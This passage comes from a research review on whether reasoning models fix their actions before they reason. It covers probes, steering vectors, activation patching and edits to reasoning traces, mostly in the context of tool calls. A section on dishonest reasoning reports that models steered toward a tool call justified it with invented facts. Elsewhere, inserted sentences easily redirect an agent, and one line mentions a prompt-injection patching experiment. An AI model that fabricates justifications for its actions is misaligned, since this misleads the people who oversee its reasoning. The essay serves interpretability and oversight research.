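| Text baseline | Train a capable reader on the same text as the probe, and add simple features of the question | The probe only picks up difficulty, wording or an answer already in the trace |
| Competing target | Train a second probe for the next option mentioned, and compare the two where the targets differ | The probe only reads the word about to be written |
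| Shuffled labels | Retrain the probe after assigning the labels at random | The score comes from uneven labels or a flaw in the test |
| Planted signal | Add a known answer signal to the activations at several strengths, and retrain | The probe failed because it could not have detected such a signal |
| Intervention | Change the decoded information and see whether the action changes | The information is present but has no influence on the action |

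As with stabilisation points, the standard in all of these tests should be the model's own final action, not the correct one.

Han and colleagues found a problem in one of their experiments by shuffling the probe's labels. With a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the probe for the next option still scored 42.6% after the shuffle, when guessing should have scored about 33%. The labels were uneven because the model tended to discuss the options in order, so they drew no conclusion from that experiment.

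The planted signals show how strongly a probe's failure suggests that the final answer is absent. On DecisionDepth, a signal at a tenth of full strength raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B's final-answer probe from 22.1% to 31.7%, so the probe would probably have detected a natural signal of that size and form. On logical deduction, a signal of the same strength left accuracy at chance, so the probe's low accuracy there is poor evidence that the final answer was absent. Even on DecisionDepth, the model could have stored the answer in a different form that the probe missed.

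An intervention needs to be checked at a place where it ought to work, and the steering by Han and colleagues failed that check. Even a successful intervention can prove less than it seems to. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B towards the task that their probe had decoded and corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random direction of the same size. The model can evidently use a signal in that direction when a researcher strengthens it, but it had made all 271 errors without the intervention.

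## The claim that models decide before they reason

Before Qwen3-4B had written any reasoning about "baby Shark", the probe put the chance of a tool call at 0.16, and the model did end up replying in words. It is tempting to conclude that the choice came first and that the ninety words of reasoning only dressed it up. Several authors put a general version of this claim into their titles: Esakkiraja and colleagues with *Therefore I am. I Think*, Jo with *Committed Before Reasoning*, and Datta and colleagues with *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

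1. A probe can decode the action from the pre-reasoning state.
2. What the probe decodes is a decision, and not a feature of the request that usually goes with the action.
3. The pre-reasoning state causes the action.
4. The reasoning that follows does not change the action.

Most of the published evidence concerns the first premise, and a model can satisfy that one while failing any of the others.

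### Predicting the action before the trace begins

In the earliest of these experiments, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) gave models small systems of equations whose steps are easy to count, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The models wrote out the steps and solved nearly all of the problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes recovered B, which takes one addition, with 99.7% accuracy before the model had written anything. For A, which takes two, accuracy never passed 54.7% before the written steps and reached 100% only while the model was writing them. When the equations were reordered so that A needed one step and B two, the results swapped. Models from three other families showed a similar pattern.

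Difficulty has a similar effect with everyday questions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained as a reasoning model. The questions asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, whether an action is socially appropriate, whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and whether a statement fits a description of how three things are ordered. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the model's internal state at the colon.

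The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models. For the last two columns, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions per task that the model had answered correctly. They replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by ellipsis | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
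|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social norms | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe was almost perfect on tasks where reasoning added nothing to accuracy. It was weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points. The other four models scored only between 0.69 and 0.78 on that task.

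On the sports questions, the probe predicted the answers very well, yet half of them changed when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning, so an answer can be easy to predict and still depend on the reasoning. On logical deduction, the ellipsis changed none of the two smaller Qwen models' 50 answers, although the probe scored only about 0.7. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't yet settled on an answer.

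The best evidence about actions comes from tool calls. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call contains requests that a model should handle by calling a tool, answering directly, asking for missing information or saying that it can't help. BFCL combines requests that a simple tool call solves with requests that no available tool fits. The probes had to predict the action the model took, whether or not it was correct.

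Before any reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dropped about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty. A more mundane explanation is that the last prompt token is the same template token in every run, while the token at the 5% mark could be any word in any sentence. This variation makes the model's leaning harder to detect with a probe, even if the leaning hasn't changed.

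The reading taken before the reasoning agreed with the reading at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the later reading matched the action almost perfectly. About 57% of When2Call requests call for a tool, so two unrelated readings would agree about half the time. The observed agreement is well above that, but on up to a fifth of requests the early reading pointed to an action the model did not take. The early reading agreed with the later one less often for gpt-oss-20b.

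Premise 1 fails for at least one choice between acting and not acting. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether to speak in a group conversation, Mendi and Bent's early probe hardly beat a text classifier. Probes at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the trace did little better, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, and AUROC rose sharply only at the end. Mendi and Bent took readings at just four points in 196 examples, so the rise could have begun anywhere in the last quarter. On complete rather than shortened conversations, they did find a modest early signal that the text alone did not explain.

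The near-perfect result for the early probe in the same experiments comes from the version fine-tuned to decide without reasoning. The original model wasn't useful for that comparison because, without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, which left hardly any variation to predict.

The type of model matters as well as the task. With gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason, the probes of Cox and colleagues were much weaker than with the chat models on every task except anachronisms. Yet Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict the same model's tool calls before it reasoned. A model can often judge whether a tool fits a request without reasoning step by step, but it apparently needs those steps to work out the order of three birds on a branch.

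### Reading the decision or reading the request

A probe that predicts tool calls may be detecting a property of the prompt. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier that reads only the text. That comparison is important because some When2Call examples come with an empty list of tools, so the text alone is enough to predict that the model won't call one. In the BFCL set, the solvable and unsolvable requests come from different collections, so a probe could do well by recognising the collection.

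Mendi and Bent ran into this second problem. In their data, the moments that called for speech came from specially written scenarios, while many that called for silence came from ordinary dialogue. The decision looked more predictable before reasoning when they mixed the two sources than when they compared moments from the same source. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between their result and the tool-call result comes from the task and how much from the stricter test.

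The probes could identify the kind of situation early. Each scenario called for one of five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. A probe identified the right kind 51% of the time before the reasoning but only 34% by the end of the trace, compared with 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The decision to speak became easier to decode over the same span. Qwen3-8B seems to have encoded the situation first and reached a decision about whether to speak during the reasoning.

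Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a similar trade-off in gpt-oss-20b. The model had to walk through a grid, drawn in text, to a goal square. A decoder reconstructed the map from the model's state with 75% accuracy before the model reasoned and 60% afterwards. A second decoder, which predicted the next ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Guessing among the four directions would give 25%.

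For plans of five or more moves, the decoder was more accurate when it used the state before the reasoning, which could suggest that the model had planned a route in advance. But the decoder got only 7.3% of five-move plans right. Random guessing would get about 0.1% right, but that baseline is too low because a path through an open grid often repeats the same direction. The decoder also missed a third of the first moves at a point where, according to Arghal and colleagues, the model gave its chosen move a probability close to 1. It must have missed information that was there, so the 41.5% is probably an underestimate.

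Other early information is about the model's own abilities. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six Qwen3 and Llama models attempt tasks without tools. They then trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict which tasks each model would fail, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. When given tools, the same models did not act on this information. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without tools. The probe decodes whether the model *needs* a tool, but the model often calls one when it doesn't. This contradicts the paper's claim that the state "already encodes the tool-call decision".

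The models that Kudo and colleagues tested on equations also computed values that the answer did not depend on. When a problem included an irrelevant third equation, probes recovered its result with 99.1% accuracy before the model wrote anything.

The strongest evidence for premise 2 comes from comparing two columns of the Gemma table. On anachronisms, the model was right 87.8% of the time. A probe that detected only the correct answer would score about 0.88 at predicting the model's answers. The probe scored 0.999, so it was following the model's own judgement, including its mistakes.

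Still, as Cox and colleagues point out, judging that a sentence is anachronistic is one step short of deciding to answer "yes". When they ran the probes' directions through the output layer, the top tokens tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible", instead of answer labels. (For Gemma 2 2B, most were unrelated fragments.) They doubt that the models contain anything as specific as a stored answer to one question. The distinction hardly matters for a simple classification question, where the judgement leaves only one sensible reply. It does matter for the song request, because a model that recognises that `set_volume` can't play music could still refuse, ask a question or adjust the volume.

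### Whether the early state causes the action

To test premise 3, a researcher would change the state at the last prompt token, leave everything after it alone, and see whether the action changes. Neither of the two main steering experiments did that.

Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the pre-reasoning states of runs that ended in a tool call, subtracted the average for runs that did not, and used the difference as their steering vector:

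v = μ_call − μ_no call

h′ = h + αv

*When a Transformer Commits to an Action* takes the vector from the pre-reasoning state but adds it both while the model processes the prompt and at every token it generates afterwards. The table shows how many actions flipped at the strongest setting, with 100 requests per cell. GLM-Z1-9B has no non-thinking mode in this set-up.

| Model and benchmark | Call suppressed, with reasoning | Call suppressed, without | Call induced, with reasoning | Call induced, without |
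|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | | 21% | |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | | 79% | |

A second tally in the paper gives 45 instead of 49 for the first cell. For GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the figures are high, the paper uses an α of 30 rather than the 12 it uses elsewhere, because the model's activations are much larger there.

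The direction of the vector matters, since a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no actions. But the difference between Qwen3-4B's two modes is hard to reconcile with the claim that the early state fixes the action. If that claim were right, steering should work at least as well without reasoning, where the choice follows directly from the prompt. Instead, steering without reasoning flipped fewer actions in all four comparisons, and about half as many or fewer in three of them. The extra flips with reasoning probably come from what happens during the trace, either because the model receives the vector hundreds more times or because of what it then writes.

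The runs that flipped also had longer original traces, on average, than the runs that resisted, in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards a call on When2Call, the original traces averaged 420 tokens for the requests that flipped and 158 for the rest. Steering thus mostly overturned choices that followed longer reasoning and left those with short traces unchanged, as one would expect if the prompt had largely settled the latter.

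Cox and colleagues added their vector only at the tokens after the prompt, including those where the model writes its answer, so the pre-reasoning state was unchanged. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the vector directly influencing which answer token the model chooses. Random vectors of the same size also had a considerable effect, and at high strengths they often flipped about half the answers, as guessing would. In the chat models, the probe's direction always did better than the random ones. In gpt-oss-20b, it made hardly any difference, even on anachronisms, where the probe had predicted the answers well.

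Three other experiments did confine the change to the prompt, and their results point in different directions.

Kudo and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's states at the end of the equation for B, from layer 12 upwards, with states from a problem that had a different number in that place. The model then wrote its own steps, and in all 2,000 problems its final answer changed to the one that fitted the other number. This shows that the replaced states affect the answer, but they sit at the digit that differs between the two problems. The replacement may have given the model a different sum, or only a different digit to copy into its written steps.

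Arghal and colleagues decoded the map from the template tokens, but patching those tokens one layer at a time had no effect on the model's moves. They changed the moves only by patching all layers at once, at either the tokens that describe the grid or the last token before the move. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

In the closest thing to a direct test, a prompt-injection experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced only the state at the last prompt token. Replacing it at the most effective layer flipped about nine in ten runs when Qwen3-4B answered immediately, but only about one in five with reasoning on.

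The prompt still matters, because the trace can draw only on the states at the prompt's tokens, what the model has written since, and the random draws. If "the pre-reasoning state" meant the states at *all* prompt positions, premise 3 would be true of every model and every task, and so uninformative about decisions. The interesting version concerns the last prompt token, because that is where the probes find the action. If a researcher overwrites the leaning there, the model can still attend to the original request and form the leaning again a few tokens later.

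### What the reasoning can still change

Kudo and colleagues repeated their patch, but supplied the steps from the original problem instead of letting the model write its own. The state in the prompt and the supplied steps now implied different answers, and the model followed the steps in all 2,000 cases. Any effect the early state had on the answer therefore came through what the model wrote.

Cox and colleagues' misleading traces had a similar but weaker effect. They overturned between 52% and 78% of correct answers on anachronisms, depending on the model, even though the probe could predict those answers almost perfectly. They overturned only 10% to 38% on social norms, where the answers were just as predictable. Cox and colleagues call such an answer "held defeasibly", meaning that the model has it before reasoning but changes it when the reasoning contradicts it.

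Both experiments put text into the trace that the model would not have written itself. They show that reasoning can change the action, which refutes the idea that the model ignores its own trace, but they don't show how often ordinary reasoning does so. For tool calls, early and late probe readings disagree on about one request in five, which suggests an upper limit on how often reasoning changes the action, since some of the disagreement must be probe error. Using forced answering, Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's choice almost never changes along the trace when it only has to select one tool from a fixed set.

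A short piece of text can also change whether a model calls a tool. Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose the response's opening sentence, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Across the six models, this cut the number of calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked less well, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. That model tended to write that it would call a tool and then fail to produce a valid call.

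When Mendi and Bent cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning halfway, 27.7% of its decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, 40.3% changed. Much of the effect comes from disturbing the format, because the model chooses to speak at nearly every opportunity when it has no proper reasoning to go on. The 27.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model relies heavily on the second half. The 12.6-point gap between the two figures is a fairer measure of how much the reasoning's content matters. It reflects the contribution of the first half, which is modest but too large to be chance.

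The best support for premise 4 is the car-wash question. Jo ran it under five system prompts, and in every condition Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 85 to 100% of sampled runs, with or without reasoning. Telling the model that the car was in the driveway did not help. Reasoning did help in a few runs, as nine of the ten recommendations to drive came in thinking mode. An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show a larger benefit, but only because a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off many traces before they reached a recommendation. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens removed most of the benefit.

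If a model gives the same wrong answer with and without reasoning, that doesn't show when it chose the answer. In the trace Jo describes, the model considers the distance, the weather and the effort, and comes close to the question of where the car is but doesn't address it. A model that began each trace undecided and overlooked the car's location every time would produce the same figures.

Jo's activation readings aren't enough to support the words "before reasoning" in the title either. The clear result comes from the token just before the recommendation, after any reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle's output was "walk" in 6 of 16 runs that later recommended walking, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. The rise between the start and the recommendation was not statistically significant.

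### A leaning, a settled choice and dishonest reasoning

The argument comes closest to holding for small models choosing whether to call a tool and for chat models answering questions they can judge immediately. Premise 1 holds in both cases and premise 2 is plausible, though for tool calls it still needs to be tested against a text baseline. Nobody has isolated the effect of the last prompt token in either case. Premise 4 is roughly true of most undisturbed runs but false when someone edits the reasoning trace. For two-step arithmetic, logical deduction and the choice to speak in a conversation, even premise 1 is doubtful.

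Even in the favourable cases, "decided" can mean less than it seems to. Suppose that a model calls a tool with probability *p* on half of all requests and with probability 1 − *p* on the other half, and that a probe can tell perfectly which half a request belongs to. The AUROC of that probe is then

*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*

If every action were only 90% likely to go one way, a probe that always identified the likelier outcome would score an AUROC of 0.90. That likelihood is well below the 98% that Bogdan and colleagues require before they treat an outcome as settled. An imperfect probe of fully settled actions could produce the same score, so the AUROC alone doesn't show whether the actions were settled.

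Higher probe scores are more informative, because no probe can predict a random draw. Cox and colleagues sampled their answers, so the 0.999 on anachronisms means that resampling from the same prompt would almost always give the same answer. The car-wash question comes close to this too. Under some of Jo's system prompts, all 20 samples recommended walking, although 20 samples can't rule out a different answer 10% of the time. For tool calls, running each request many times from the prompt would show how many calls the prompt settles and how many it only makes likely.

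A further question is whether the trace is honest. Much of the alarm about early decisions comes from the steered traces. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models sort the steered responses into six categories, and kept the cases on which both agreed. In 108 of the 161 runs where steering had induced a tool call, the steered model justified the call with invented facts, default values or user intentions. In another 48, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it, as in the song example.

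When steering suppressed a tool call, the model made things up in only 4 of 88 flipped runs. Instead, it hesitated, changed direction or argued for the other action. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B was almost certain to call the search tool before steering, with a probe reading of 0.9992. Under steering, its reasoning questioned whether the tool needed a state after the city's name and ran nearly three times as long, and the model then asked the user for more details. This difference from steering toward a call makes sense, since a model can avoid a suitable tool just by being a little too cautious but has to make up a reason to call an unsuitable one.

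Cox and colleagues found similar inventions. When steered towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, a model wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Other steered traces stated only true facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer reached the output without passing through the reasoning. But the steering vector was also acting on the answer tokens, so it alone could have changed the answer at the last moment. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, 108 traces contained both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which looks more like damaged reasoning than a skilful defence of a fixed answer.

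These traces show that a model can write a fluent case for an action caused by steering, but they don't show that it does this without steering. The vector acts on every token of the trace, so the false claim about Messi may have come first and the answer may have followed from it. There is also no reason to think the model could have reported the real cause of its action.

In an ordinary run, the reasoning trace can be accurate even if the model leaned strongly one way before the reasoning began. The mismatch between "play baby Shark" and `set_volume` may produce both the early reading of 0.16 and the later sentence that the tool can't play music. The leaning would come first, but the sentence would still give the true reason. To show that the trace was inaccurate, whether through dishonesty or error, a researcher would have to find that the stated reason didn't affect the action and that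 something the trace left out did. A probe at the last prompt token can't establish either.

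## How late the action can still be changed

A stabilisation point halfway through a reasoning trace describes a trace that nobody disturbed, so it doesn't establish that later attempts to change the action would fail. The program around the model can discard a tool call at any point before running it, whatever the model favoured. It is harder to determine how late a change to the text or the activations can still lead the model itself to choose a different action.

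### One sentence against a settled preference

The maze agent of Okcu and colleagues provides evidence on when an agent settles on an action and how easily it changes course afterwards. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. Before each move, it sees the grid but none of its earlier moves, and writes a reasoning trace with a median length of 1,480 tokens. The researchers forced the model to choose a move at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 traces.

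The preferred move stopped changing a median of 49% of the way through the trace, after about six switches and with a median of 524 tokens still to come. The probability of the eventual move rose gradually, from an average of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. It rose in nearly the same way at cuts made before any candidate move appeared in the trace, so copying from the text does not explain the rise.

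Traces varied widely around the median. The shortest quarter settled at 0.32 and the longest quarter at 0.60. Moves to the right settled earliest, at 0.39, and the model already leaned towards them before it began reasoning. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the favoured move changed at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

Adding a sentence saying that the agent's second-choice move was correct switched the forced choice less often as the agent became more confident, but still in most cases.

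| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Choices that switched to the named move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

In the last row, the second choice has a probability of at most 0.05, so the log-odds against it are at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. One sentence moved them by more than that in five of eight cases. The model is usually more confident later in the trace, so part of the resistance to switching at high confidence is associated with position. Holding position constant shrank the correlation between confidence and switching from −0.42 to −0.18.

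A larger edit had a similar effect. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt for one decision with reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. When forced to choose, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, and the prompt's original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning barely helped, and the model produced the intended move in only 1.0% of cases.

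### Why a stable preference is still open to new text

The stabilisation point comes from comparing readings along a single trace, which the model generated itself. Once the model favours a move, it mostly generates text that agrees with it, so the rest of the trace seldom tests that preference. Every forward pass computes the next token from all the text so far, including any sentence someone has just inserted, and the model has no separate place to store a final choice that this text can't affect.

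Resampling barely shows that the action can still be changed. Suppose a sentence would always change the action, but the model writes it in only one run out of 10,000. That sentence lowers the action's share of the resampled outcomes by only 0.0001.

The switches in the maze might not have lasted, because a model forced to choose may have just repeated the last move named, as Garcia's models repeated wrong closing lines. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) alters a model's own reasoning at fixed steps and then lets the same model continue, a design that could settle whether such switches last. It reports that changes of style, like factual errors, can hinder recovery.

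*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) also lets the model continue. It cuts failed traces just after the faulty step and inserts either a confidence rating of 95%, 50% or 10%, or a sentence saying the step contains an error. The four models responded to the inserted ratings, but their own ratings rarely reflected the errors. A model may therefore still be able to change course long after its own reasoning has stopped leading it to do so.

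The content of the inserted text probably matters as much as its timing. Okcu and colleagues asked the maze agent about nearby walls, the key and the door throughout its reasoning. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of these reports was correct. In three cases the agent walked into a wall it could correctly report. Reminding such an agent of the wall might do less than naming a better move, though the experiment did not compare the two.

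### Edits to the activations

Edits to the same agent's internal state worked far less well than text. Okcu and colleagues targeted the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced answer, where a trained readout could predict how decisive the model was. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the trace. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the state with the corresponding part from another run never produced the intended switch, while replacing the whole state at all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

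These results do not show that text always has more influence than an activation edit. The readout at this site predicted how confident the model was, not which move it favored. The researchers also had no direction known to control moves in this model, so the edit may have failed because of the vector rather than the site. The comparison is uneven too, because a written sentence passes through every layer and names the new move, while the edit changed one layer and left the rest of the trace, which supported the old move, unchanged.

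*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite order for backtracking, where a model goes back on an answer it has just proposed. Adding a confidence direction at the last token of the proposal controlled backtracking more reliably than rewording the trace to sound more or less confident. That edit acts just before the model either doubts the answer or moves on. It only has to change how sure the model is, whereas choosing a different answer requires information about the alternative.

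In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with three million parameters to solve puzzles by combining six numbers into a target, with explicit steps for backing out of dead ends. By the end of a trace, probes predicted whether the solution would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Yet no steering direction they tried consistently improved the solutions, even vectors optimised to make the correct answer more likely. A plausible reason is that the correct step differs from puzzle to puzzle, so a single vector can't make the model multiply 10 by 50 in one and subtract 75 in the next.

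### Steering early and steering late

When a single vector does work, its timing can matter a lot. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that are more active when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Sparse autoencoders resemble the transcoders described earlier but reconstruct a state instead of an MLP's output. The researchers then told models to answer directly, without explanation, and strengthened one or a few of these features only at the first generated token.

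Llama-3.1-8B solved 24.5% of school mathematics problems when answering directly, 73.3% with one feature strengthened at layer 19, and 79.3% when asked to reason. In one example, strengthening the feature changed the most likely first token from an answer-like symbol or number to "Let", the start of an explanation. Strengthening the single feature had much less effect if the researchers began after the first token. With ten features strengthened together, the effect declined more gradually the longer the researchers waited.

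This experiment was likely to favour the first token because He and colleagues had selected the features by their activity there. Some direct answers are also only about three tokens long, so once the model has written "16", steering it towards reasoning comes too late to prevent a direct answer. When the prompt already asked for reasoning, the same steering changed accuracy on these problems by between −0.1 and 4.8 points across six models. The first token is evidently a good place to switch a model into reasoning, but it may not be the best place to change the conclusion of reasoning already under way.

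He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested that second case in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*. They sampled 32 traces per question and divided each into phases by relative progress. For each phase, they learned a direction that separates successful from unsuccessful traces of the same question, so that it wouldn't merely track difficulty. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B in one phase at a time, adding that phase's direction only when the model's state scored below a reference level.

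| Phase steered | Mathematics accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Logic accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | | | 74.6% | | |
| 1 | 83.3% | 32.2% | 3.3% | 76.0% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 25.8% | 2.5% | 70.6% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 36.8% | 19.6% |
| 4 | 79.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
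| 5 | 79.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% |

On the school mathematics problems, steering had much effect only in the first two phases, although probes worked better on the later ones. He and colleagues explain that a late state lies close to the outcome, which helps a probe, while an early edit affects more of the remaining reasoning. The results on the logic task are less orderly. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 75 questions, on which steering in the first phase would have corrected 11 answers and made 10 correct answers wrong. Steering in the third phase still changed many answers, but it lowered accuracy.

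Changing the answer may still have been possible in the last two phases, despite the zeros for mathematics. The traces there had the same average length and spread as without steering, so the vector may hardly have acted, perhaps because few states fell below the reference level. The researchers also steered at the final layer, whose output no attention head at a later token reads. The vector could therefore influence the rest of the trace only by changing which words the model wrote, and early steering gave those words more time to take effect. Steering at a middle layer, whose output later tokens can attend to directly, might work in different phases.

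### Correcting a wrong course and derailing a right one

When asked to continue "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes writes the correct "Naypyidaw" and sometimes the incorrect "Yangon". The first sampled word steers the run toward one answer or the other. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, found that repeated sampling gave both right and wrong continuations on 27 of 61 prompts. For eight of these prompts, Akarlar took the state at the newest token from a run with the opposite outcome, copied it in one layer at a time, and let the model continue.

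At the best layer for each direction, the patch made 87.5% of the correct runs go wrong but corrected only 33.3% of the wrong ones. Akarlar concludes that a hallucination is easy to enter and hard to leave. If so, editing a model's state mid-response is more likely to cause an error than to fix one.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because it has no baseline for how often correct runs go wrong without a patch. When Akarlar sampled the prompts again, 10.4% of the responses were correct. Across all 27 prompts, 55% of ordinary samples were wrong, 32% were right, and the rest were unclear. A patch that disturbed a correct run nonspecifically could therefore let the model return to its usual wrong answer. A baseline would require continuing the correct runs from the same token without a patch and counting how many go wrong.

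The peaks are also weak evidence because the results vary so much between sweeps. Each rate comes from 24 trials, and each of the two peaks is the highest rate among 28 layers. A single patch at layer 20, just after the first word, derailed 87.5% of runs in one sweep and 58.3% in another. The same patch corrected 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of wrong runs in three sweeps.

The evidence on timing is limited because the differences between conditions are about as large as those between repeats of the same condition. The success rate for correction fell from 29.2% at the first step to 12.5% by the third, while the rate for derailing stayed between 58% and 67% regardless of the patch's timing. Repeating the corrective patch over four steps raised its success rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Correction would plausibly need an early or repeated patch, because each new word of a false story gives the model more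 false text to continue.

In other interventions, derailing the model was not generally easier than correcting it. The first-phase steering on mathematics problems corrected about a third of the wrong answers and broke one in thirty of the right ones. In the shape-generating model of Plattner and colleagues, inserting an activation from a healthy run repaired a broken run, but inserting one from a broken run did not disrupt a healthy run.

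### When an agent settles over several steps

An agent that searches for documents can settle on an interpretation over several rounds of reasoning and tool use. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, where many questions require information from several documents. They ran each question ten times and measured how similar the model's states were across runs after each step, which they call "representational commitment".

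At the fourth step, questions whose runs had more similar internal states showed less variation in the number of steps taken, with a correlation of −0.35. The similarity of the retrieved text, a much simpler measure, had a stronger correlation with this variation, at −0.63, and the association with internal states disappeared once the analysis accounted for it. Runs that retrieve the same documents end up in similar states and behave similarly, so similar states need not mean that the model has committed to an action.

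The association was also absent on the hard questions, and the agent's states were about as similar on questions it consistently got wrong as on those it got right. Despite the paper's title, these results don't show that the agent committed too soon. To show that, Mehta and Datta would have to observe an agent settle on a course and then fail to use evidence that should have changed it, and they acknowledge that they did not.

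They also tried to influence the settling. After the third step, they added either an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy or a neutral passage of the same length.

| Text added after step 3 | Relative variation in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral passage | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral passage. Compared with the ordinary agent, the reduction was 15%, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and accuracy did not improve. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction as a general remedy because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation. Steering at a single layer in the fourth step was no better. It made the runs more consistent on two of five questions, had no effect or the opposite effect on the other three, and sometimes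 disrupted the reasoning.

If shared evidence explains most of the settling, changing what the agent reads next is a more promising way to redirect it than editing its state. Mehta and Datta propose an experiment that would help test this by varying the reasoning while keeping the documents fixed.

### Predicting whether steering will work

A developer who steers a model usually finds out whether the steering worked by reading the complete response. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried to predict the result from the first few tokens. They generated 1.4 million responses from three models with up to three billion parameters, steering them toward 150 properties such as emojis, an explicit warning or the persona of a caring friend.

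Steering succeeded in 11 to 23% of cases, depending on the model and method. These averages cover every strength tested, so a well-chosen strength would do better. Vectors that were too weak left the response without the intended property, and those that were too strong made it incoherent. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between properties.

The predictor compares the model's states with and without the vector over the same opening tokens, then classifies each attempt as too weak, successful or too strong. It scored about 0.7 on properties it had not seen in training, where 1 would be perfect. When it misclassified successful attempts, it most often labeled them too weak. A search over strengths that used the predictor found about 98% of the successes that an exhaustive search found, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

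The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the information the predictor used, according to its importance scores. But Fan and colleagues sampled only the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens, so the result doesn't show how much a later token, such as token 500, matters. Their tests also concern the general character of a response. When a model reasons at length before choosing a tool, a vector could visibly change the opening sentences without changing the choice.

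### Choosing the token and the layer

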